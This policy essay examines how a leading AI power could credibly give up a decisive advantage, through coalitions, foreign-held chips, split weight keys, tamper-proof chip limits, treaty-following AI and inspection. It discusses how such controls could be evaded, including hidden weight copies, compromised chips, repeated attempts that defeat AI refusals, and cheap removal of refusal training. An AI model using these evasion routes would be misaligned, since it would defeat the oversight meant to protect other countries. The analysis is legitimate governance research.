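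Having many members would also make a project's work harder to keep secret from outsiders. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that this problem alone could make such a project undesirable. Forethought accepts that more members could weaken security, which is partly why its proposal starts with countries that are used to sharing secrets.

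### Seizure by the host

Forethought worries that the United States might take over the coalition's data centres after they produce AGI. It therefore proposes putting half of them abroad, giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to off switches, and dividing the encrypted weights among the founders. These measures work only if the country hosting the chips can't remove the protections.

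The other founders could also threaten to stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, but the power shift problem applies here too. The chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, and in that time AI might help the United States make its own chips and machines.

Forethought's political argument is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, and that each member would insist on protection against the others. If each of the nine founding governments independently had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that six would do so, enough to unlock the weights, would be about one in 16,000. But the chances may not be independent, because the same crisis could affect several countries at once. An authoritarian government in Washington would also control half the compute and a majority of the votes by itself.

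China or the United States would gain less by seizing their joint laboratory. The country that seized it could take the buildings and stop its partner from getting the next model, but the partner would still have the current model and the compute to run it.

### Deadlock in an emergency

Suppose a dangerous AI system escaped and the coalition had to release a powerful new model to stop it. Releasing a model is a major decision, so four founders could block it by refusing to agree. They might honestly believe that the new model was more dangerous than the escaped one.

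When Intelsat's members disagreed on certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the support required beyond the American vote fell from 12.5% of the vote to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. An AI project could shorten the delay to a few hours. However, a member that expected to win under the lower threshold would have little reason to compromise before the threshold fell.

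The project could instead make it easy to switch systems off and hard to deploy new ones. This would help with an accident inside its own data centres, but would do little against a system running somewhere else. It would also make wrongful shutdowns more likely. If the leader of any one of nine founding countries could shut everything down, and each had a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17%.

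In the US–China plan, each country would have its own version of the model, so either could respond to an emergency without the other's consent. For the same reason, neither could veto the other's use of its version in a war, so each would have to rely on being strong enough to retaliate.

### A hegemon with several members

A coalition could frighten the countries outside it more than a single leading power would. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project could give power back to others, for example by publishing its models, but it could also choose not to. A coalition would be harder to stop than one country because it would have stronger armed forces and fewer rivals, and might control the whole chip supply chain.

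Sharing the advantage among allies can solve the Cincinnatus problem inside the coalition but make it worse for countries outside it. Forethought recommends temporary rules, large benefits for other countries, and credible assurances that the coalition won't violate their sovereignty, but it doesn't explain what would make those assurances credible.

Under the draft treaty, countries outside the coalition would be "in good standing" if they stayed below the limit on training and didn't attack members. They would get restricted access to the coalition's models, trade in AI products, and a promise to respect their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. The coalition's members would decide which countries were in good standing and shut the rest out of AI-related trade.

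China has about 17% of the world's people, so its share of that 10% would be roughly 0.9% of the project. Even if it also bought the whole 23% on offer to new members, it would have about 24%, too little to block a major decision alone. China might value the income and the access to models, but a share this small would give it little protection. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, partly because it fears what they would do with it. That fear is reasonable, but keeping China's share small means relying on a promise to reassure the country most able to start a war over the project.

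Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would do more to prevent that war, because it would make the two strongest rivals equal partners. But it would leave Europe, India, Russia and everyone else facing two countries with far better AI than their own, and Goldstein and Salib offer them nothing. Two equal powers might compete for allies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, or they might agree to divide up the world.

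### Who moves first?

Two rivals might both want a joint project and still fail to start one. In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines onwards. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were working. A few days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and arranging controls afterwards.

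The Soviets wanted the Americans to give up their monopoly on the bomb before the United States could see inside the Soviet Union, while the Americans wanted the Soviets to open up their country and stop their own bomb programme while the United States was still armed. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Rendall and colleagues expect plans for an international AI monopoly to run into some of the same obstacles.

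The two sides could reduce this problem by moving together in small steps. Suppose the United States has to transfer 40 units of compute to China, and China has to open all its data centres to inspectors. If the United States transferred everything first, China could keep the 40 units and refuse the inspections. Instead, they could split the exchange into eight rounds. In each round, the United States would transfer 5 units and China would open an eighth of its data centres on the same day. A side that cheated in any one round would gain little and would lose the benefits of all the later ones.

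The last round would be the hardest, because there would be no later exchanges to lose. It would help if the joint project kept producing something valuable that a country would lose by cheating. Some steps, such as revealing a secret laboratory, also can't be split into smaller ones. And if AI improved quickly between rounds, the same 5 units might be worth much more by the end.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests a modest first step. Governments would agree beforehand on a threshold for the start of very rapid AI progress, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention, in which countries that verifiably paused too would have a role. The current US lead is large enough to allow a one-month pause even if no other country joined. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*,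 a short forum post, similarly recommends that countries set achievable milestones for cooperation and strengthen them over time.

It may be easier to start with safety research than with compute. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them.

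### The case for not building it

Katzke and Futerman argue that nobody should race to build a decisive advantage. They grant the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner military dominance. On that assumption, they argue, a country could build it without provoking an attack only if its rivals were unaware of what superintelligence could do, were deceived about how close the country was, or believed that they could still win. If the rivals were unaware, there would be no race. Deceiving them would be difficult with so large a project. And if they still had a good chance of winning, the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

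Fear of a rival can still make a government build something it considers dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead. It would hold back if it were confident that the risk from China was below 10%.

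They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will, so even poor verification would be enough.

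This depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back before holding back itself. If it were above 10, each country would prefer to race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they expect even the winner to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A government that expected to win safely would set it much higher.

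Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model that allows for such differences and assumes that a country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether the country is better off pausing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead it is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain it is that superintelligence is possible.

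In a simplified version, two equally capable countries each have a 50% chance of winning safely if both put safety first. If one races while the other is careful, its chance of winning rises to 90%, but 15% of its wins end in catastrophe. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C, then racing against a careful rival is worth 0.765 − 0.135C, while being careful too is worth 0.5. Racing is therefore the worse choice if a catastrophe is more than about twice as bad as a safe win is good.

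Roussel and colleagues find four possible results. Both countries may pause, both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while its rival races because it sees a chance to catch up. A leading power that paused to reassure others could end up in that position. They also find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less, and a joint project could make winning matter less.

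Goldstein and Salib would object that a pause sacrifices too many peaceful benefits. Katzke and Futerman reply that a ban could cover only the largest general-purpose projects and leave most civilian AI alone. The two sides disagree about how much of the benefit depends on superintelligence. If ordinary AI can cure most diseases, giving up superintelligence would sacrifice much less of that benefit.

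Forethought's coalition would instead pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. This could bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a larger lead would leave the project freer to slow down at dangerous moments. But that lead would also give outsiders more reason to attack.

If no one builds the advantage, no one has to give it back, but the restraint has to last. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so an agreement between the United States and China alone might not hold for long. A joint project could at least try to defend its members against whatever others built.

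### What the two governments are doing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that Beijing is trying to get there first. They blame much of the talk of a race on Americans, including technology companies that would benefit from it. The Trump administration says it wants global dominance in AI, but it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China's public behaviour doesn't rule out a secret programme, but it gives Washington some reason to test Beijing's interest in cooperation before assuming the worst.

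On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for reporting incidents would be a sensible early step towards a joint project, because neither side has to give up any compute to use it. But in these talks neither government has promised to share its best models or limit its lead.

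## Can control of chips, models and weapons be arranged so that the leader cannot keep the advantage?

Under most agreements, the leading power would still hold the chips, models and weapons that give it its advantage. It could instead give other countries some physical or technical control over them while it still needs their goodwill. Controls that made abuse impossible would be a foreclosure guarantee, but most of those proposed would only make abuse slower or more expensive.

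Patell and Guest call the boldest of these ideas speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today, because it would have to give up some of its sovereignty.

### Chips on foreign soil

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. Americans would still use the chips remotely to train and run models. If the United States tried to end another country's independence, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

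Patell and Guest raise three objections to escrow. The first concerns when the owner gets its deposit back. If the deposit were money, an aggressive leader could wait for its return and attack the next day. Chips avoid this problem because the host can keep them indefinitely while their owner uses them. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit a fixed time after the leader's AI reached some agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

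The size of the deposit is harder to settle. Because of the power shift problem, losing a sum that would hurt the leader today might matter little to it later. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the leader's economy grows, or choosing something AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government on the verge of dominating the world would probably not stop just to avoid losing artefacts.

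Chips may work better because the leader might need them to dominate anyone. Suppose it has 90 units of compute, keeps 50 of them abroad, and needs 60 to gain a decisive advantage. If the host country destroys those 50, the leader has only 40 and can't dominate its rivals. But this protection ends if the leader builds another 20 units at home or finds methods that need only 40.

The third objection is that a leader with a decisive advantage might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both places at once. If it had an independent 70% chance of success in each place, it would have a 49% chance of succeeding in both. But the same cyberweapons might work in both places, so the chance could be closer to 70%. And if the attack took only an hour, it might be over before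 the host noticed, even if the leader used the host's own data centres for it.

A host that was an ally and relied on American protection might hesitate to destroy American property. A rival host might invent a violation so that it could keep the chips, but the agreement could reduce this temptation by allowing the host to destroy the chips but never to use them.

### Keys that several countries hold

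The leader could also encrypt its model weights and divide the key among several countries, as Forethought proposes for its coalition. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret so that any three of five holders can recover it, while any two learn nothing. The secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. Any three holders can work out the parabola from their points, but two cannot because infinitely many parabolas pass through the same two points.

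Suppose the five holders are the leader, an ally, a rival and two neutral countries. The leader and its ally need one more key to unlock the model, so they only have to bribe or threaten one neutral country. The rival can block them only if both neutral countries also refuse. In general, if a model needs k of n keys, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to keep it locked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses similar voting rules but gives the number as n − k, which is one too few.

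The rival and the two neutral countries could also unlock the model against the leader's wishes. Aarne and Petrie warn that members might collude in this way to make a leading AI developer share its technology. But if the leader had promised to share and then refused, the other members might want this to happen.

Requiring more keys makes the model harder to abuse, but also harder to use in an emergency. Suppose the ally always supports the leader, and each neutral country has a 20% chance of going along with an attack on the rival. In a real emergency, the rival and the neutral countries each have a 70% chance of agreeing to unlock the model. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

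| Keys required | Refusals that block | Chance the leader can unlock the model to attack the rival | Chance it can unlock the model in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 36% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4% | 78% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0% | 34% |

Whether the leader can keep its advantage also depends on what happens if the holders can't agree. If the leader needs their consent to give its models to other countries, it can use its own veto to keep its advantage forever. Chips that stop working unless other countries renew a licence would end that advantage by default.

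Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of licence for chips. Under the first, a signature from any one of several major states keeps a chip running, so they would all have to agree to switch it off. This protects a country from blackmail, but it also protects a leader that has one loyal ally among those states. The second lets each bloc disable much of the others' compute. A rival with that power would be much safer, but it could also make unreasonable demands.

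Divided keys have two serious gaps. The leader could keep an unencrypted copy of the weights, or copy them the first time the other countries helped to unlock them. To close these gaps, the chips would have to keep the weights secret from their owner during both training and use.

### Limits built into the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could prevent the leader from keeping its advantage. A second processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world and could read all data going in and out. A sealed case would protect both. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

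The second processor could certify how much computing a training run had used without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run that hadn't passed a safety test. It would need new software every three months or so, and would block the chip if the software expired. In one version, new software would work only if all the major states in the agreement had signed it, so no government could change the rules alone.

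A system like this could enforce an expiry date. The agreement might let the leader run its emergency models for two years, after which its chips would stop unless other countries signed an extension. But any country with a veto could then shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country had secretly freed its own chips from the limits, it could use its veto to disable its rivals' chips. They suggest letting a majority extend the use of the old software, though with only three blocs, two could still use their votes to extract concessions from the third.

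The chips could also make it safer to share models. The leader could send an encrypted model to a rival's data centres. The rival could use the model privately for as long as it liked, but couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards. So the leader could give up its monopoly on a dangerous model without letting the model spread.

A leader would probably prefer a narrower promise, such as not building weapons that threaten other countries' survival, because it could then keep the rest of its lead. Aarne and Petrie expect rivals to want more, perhaps a limit on the leader's overall capabilities or a veto over its largest training runs. If the leader later invented a dangerous weapon that nobody had thought to ban, a rival might be too far behind to bargain over it.

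The rules can cover only what a chip can detect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in computer systems. The computation is the same whether the model's owner wants to fix the weaknesses or exploit them.

Each country would also worry about secret flaws in chips made by the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest having two blocs each supply a processor for a device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model, and inspectors would almost certainly miss a single device.

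Even if the chips worked, a country might still want to abandon the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A country does better to keep the agreement if

W(1 − d)p < 1

Suppose racing has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the value of winning the race is 1.5, the agreement holds as long as the first country to break it has less than about a 74% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If the value is 2, that chance must be below 56%. A leader close to a decisive advantage might put its chance at 95% and would then break the agreement in either case, so the limits have to take effect well before a leader gets that close.

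Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations would often make an agreement more stable than chips that prevent them. If the chips only report, other countries can abandon the limits as soon as they catch a cheat. If the chips enforce the limits, a country that evades them gains more, because its rivals are still bound. Enforcement would be better if even a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

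### Weapons that only defend

The leader could also limit the weapons its AI helps to build. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use for attack. Patell and Guest suggest that such a weapon might fire only after detecting an attack by someone else. A simpler version would rely on location, such as a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace.

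The electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. They stop a rogue officer from launching a missile, but not the government that holds the codes.

A rival would need to check that the locks were real, that the leader couldn't remove them, and that it had few weapons without locks. The weapons would also have to be hard to fool. The leader might unlock its own weapons for a first strike by feeding them false evidence that it was under attack. A rival might hide a real attack so that the leader's defences stayed locked. Patell and Guest add that during negotiations, each side would have a reason to propose conditions it secretly knew how to fake. A location limit is easier to agree on because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

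Even a purely defensive weapon might help an aggressor. A perfect missile shield, for example, would make it safer for its owner to attack with other weapons. Aarne and Petrie list highly advanced missile defence among the technologies that could undermine deterrence, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 for much the same reason. So defensive weapons would reassure a rival only if the leader had little to attack with, or if the rival had an equally good shield.

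### Systems that shut down after an attack

Under what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, a first strike by the leader would trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys some of its important assets. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres, but the assets could also be weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure. Unlike escrow, this wouldn't depend on a foreign government having the courage to act.

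The damage would come too late to save the victim, so the device would work only by deterring the attack. For that, the leader would have to need those assets after the attack and believe that it couldn't disconnect the switch beforehand.

The leader would also need to trust that the shutdown would not be triggered by mistake. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one in 20 years. A false alarm could disable the leader's defences, so an enemy might try to cause one just before attacking. Patell and Guest consider a way to cancel the shutdown, but a leader with a decisive advantage might use that mechanism to escape punishment.

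A temporary lock would do less harm if it were triggered by mistake. The leader might lose access to a data centre for a month, for example, and get it back if investigators found no attack. But an aggressive leader might accept losing one data centre for a month in return for permanent dominance.

### How long would it take to rebuild?

A leader that broke its promise could try to rebuild whatever it lost as a result. A device's strength depends largely on how long rebuilding would take, because other countries need that time to notice the violation and respond. If they need two months to confirm the violation and ten more to rearm or restart their own AI programmes, a device that holds the leader back for six months won't protect them.

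The leader that had 90 units of compute and lost the 50 it kept abroad would need 25 months to get back to 90 if it installed two new units a month. But if better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, its remaining 40 units would match its old capability in about nine months without any new chips. If it kept installing chips too, it would get there in six.

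If the rival's methods improve just as fast, the leader won't restore its old advantage by regaining its old capability, and the number of chips will matter more. But the leader may not need that advantage. If a certain level of AI is enough to design a new weapon, the leader could build the weapon as soon as it reached that level.

The time a leader would need to rebuild its advantage varies greatly. A hidden copy of the model weights could be running within hours, training a replacement might take months, and building its own chip factories could take years. Aarne and Petrie point out that no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. Others would then have time to react if a leader tried to leave an agreement by making unrestricted chips, though the leader could stockpile chips beforehand.

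Countries would therefore have to keep reassessing a device after agreeing on it. A deposit that would set the leader back two years at today's pace might set it back only a few months once AI did most of the research and engineering.

### AI that refuses to help

The leader could also build AI systems that refuse to help it dominate other countries. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, but automation might remove that check, and these systems would partly replace it. AI companies already publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these documents also include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter.

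Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless these would break a particular treaty. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), an agent would first consider whether an action might violate the treaty, then decide whether to go ahead. A treaty might forbid agents to attack another country's critical infrastructure or support a coup there. Governments would then have less need to monitor everything their rivals' agents did, so they might be more willing to sign such a treaty.

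*Mind The Gap* objects that Maas and Olasunkanmi don't deal properly with the fact that language models are probabilistic. The same model can respond differently to similar requests. If an agent refuses 99% of forbidden orders and each attempt is independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 attempts will work.

Dominating a country would take more than getting one AI agent to comply once. If a plan needed hundreds of agents to cooperate for months, frequent refusals could ruin it. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so an argument that persuaded one agent might persuade them all.

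Some developers already tell their models not to help with seizures of power. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

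The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's legitimate efforts to shut it down or retrain it. This is sensible because Anthropic may need to correct a model with bad values. But it means that if Claude refuses an order, the company, or a government that had taken it over, could still train a more obedient replacement. An essay in Lawfare observes that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over the model.

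The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A foreign government would worry most about the models used by the American armed forces. It would also notice that an American company decided what counts as illegitimate. A coalition of democracies might regard an attack on a dictatorship as legitimate. A rule about sovereignty would therefore probably reassure Beijing more than a general rule about power.

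Published rules are also weak evidence of how a model will behave. Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* calls it unclear whether Anthropic has built the constitution into Claude's training or is hoping that the model will absorb rules laid over it. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced, were much more willing than Claude models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI's o3 did better, so at that time a model's reliability depended heavily on how its developer had trained it.

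Those requests were obviously harmful. A president who ordered an attack might call it self-defence and show the model secret intelligence it couldn't check. A useful test would include such orders, some justified and some not, because a model that refused all of them couldn't help its country defend itself.

Even a model that passed every test would give a rival limited reassurance, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse requests. Patell and Guest suggest that the government could publish a procedure for changing the rules, audit any removal of the limits, and give few people access to unrestricted versions. These steps would slow abuse and make it more likely that someone objected, but they wouldn't stop a government willing to ignore its own procedures.

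### Proving that nothing is hidden

These devices are useless if the leader has a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that a country's declared computing is what it claims to be and that the country is doing no undeclared computing, in either known or hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips did. Separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use to check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying could reveal what the hardware did not detect.

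If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 98%. With only the three that depend on people, it would be 88%. Governments could use these three soonest, since Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers have made a lot of progress. But a small, loyal team might defeat all three at once, and the more work it could give to AI systems, the fewer people there would be to interview or to become whistleblowers.

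The proposals also cover only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. That is enough to catch a large training run, but a stolen or secretly copied model might need far fewer chips to do harm. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could also confirm that a country had followed a rule without knowing whether the rule made anyone safer.

Imperfect inspection could make a leader's promise more believable. If a rival thought there was a 40% chance that the leader had a secret project, and inspectors with an 88% chance of finding one found nothing, the rival's estimate would fall to about 7%. Whether this was low enough to reassure the rival would depend on what it thought the project could do.

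### Successors and inventions

Any limits on today's AI would also have to survive in every later system it helped to build. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing them on intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 60%. If AI speeds up its own development, ten generations might not take long.

Inspectors could check each new system, but they would have to keep up with development. Patell and Guest also consider a trigger that would disable the leader's existing assets if it began building unrestricted systems. Other countries would still have to detect the new project, and the leader could accept the loss if the new system was good enough.

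Useful inventions can have military uses. For example, better ocean sensors could help scientists study the climate and help a navy find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. To guarantee that a country made no such military advances, inspectors might have to monitor all of its research. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could become more practical if AI systems running on chips with built-in limits did most research, but it would still be very intrusive.

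A more realistic rule might allow the research and restrict what the leader builds with it. Inspectors can't easily tell what a scientist has learned, but they may notice a new fleet of submarine-hunting drones. Such a rule wouldn't work for inventions that need little equipment, such as a new way to break into military computers.

### The danger of fixing the wrong rules

Limits that are harder to remove are more reassuring, but a permanent limit could be a disaster if it were wrong. A rule that AI must always respect sovereignty might prevent a country from helping to stop a genocide. Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could also lock in malicious principles. A government could describe its rules as a guarantee of peace and use them to stay in power.

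Anthropic faces a similar problem on a smaller scale in deciding how hard Claude's constitution should be to amend. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi argues that it is much too early to make amendment difficult, because the document is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. Rivals of a leading AI power, however, would want at least the rules that protect them to be hard to change.

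Requiring several countries to agree to changes is probably the best compromise. The leader couldn't remove a limit alone, but the countries could correct it together if it proved harmful. Aarne and Petrie discuss going further with rules that can only be loosened, which would stop governments from adding abusive restrictions. But it would also stop them from tightening the rules if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected. They also suggest guaranteeing that a basic level of computing would always be allowed.

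### What could be ready in time?

Some parts of these devices already exist, but few of them could yet reassure a rival that feared for its survival.

| Device | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held abroad | Foreign data centres that customers use remotely | A host with an agreed right to destroy the chips |
| Divided keys | The mathematics and software for splitting a key | Chips that can keep weights secret from their owner |
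| Built-in chip limits | Some security features on commercial chips | Tamper-proof hardware that all sides trust |
| Defence-only weapons | Locks on nuclear weapons, and simple location limits | Weapons that can reliably recognise an attack |
| Automatic disabling | Switches that can turn equipment off | A trigger that is hard to fake or disconnect |
| AI that refuses | Published rules, and training to follow them | Reliable refusals that a rival can verify |
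| Inspection | Interviews, whistleblower programmes and spying | Tested equipment for monitoring chips |

Petrie and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that developing highly secure chips and the methods for checking them could take several years. Governments would therefore have to start before they were sure they needed them. Companies already want to protect their models better from theft, and export controls give them a reason to track their chips, so early versions might appear without any international agreement.

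If powerful AI arrives first, countries will have to rely on simpler methods that they can set up much faster, such as placing chips abroad, stationing inspectors at known data centres and protecting whistleblowers. A leader could probably get around these eventually. They would be most useful while the leader still depended on foreign suppliers and its rivals could still respond.
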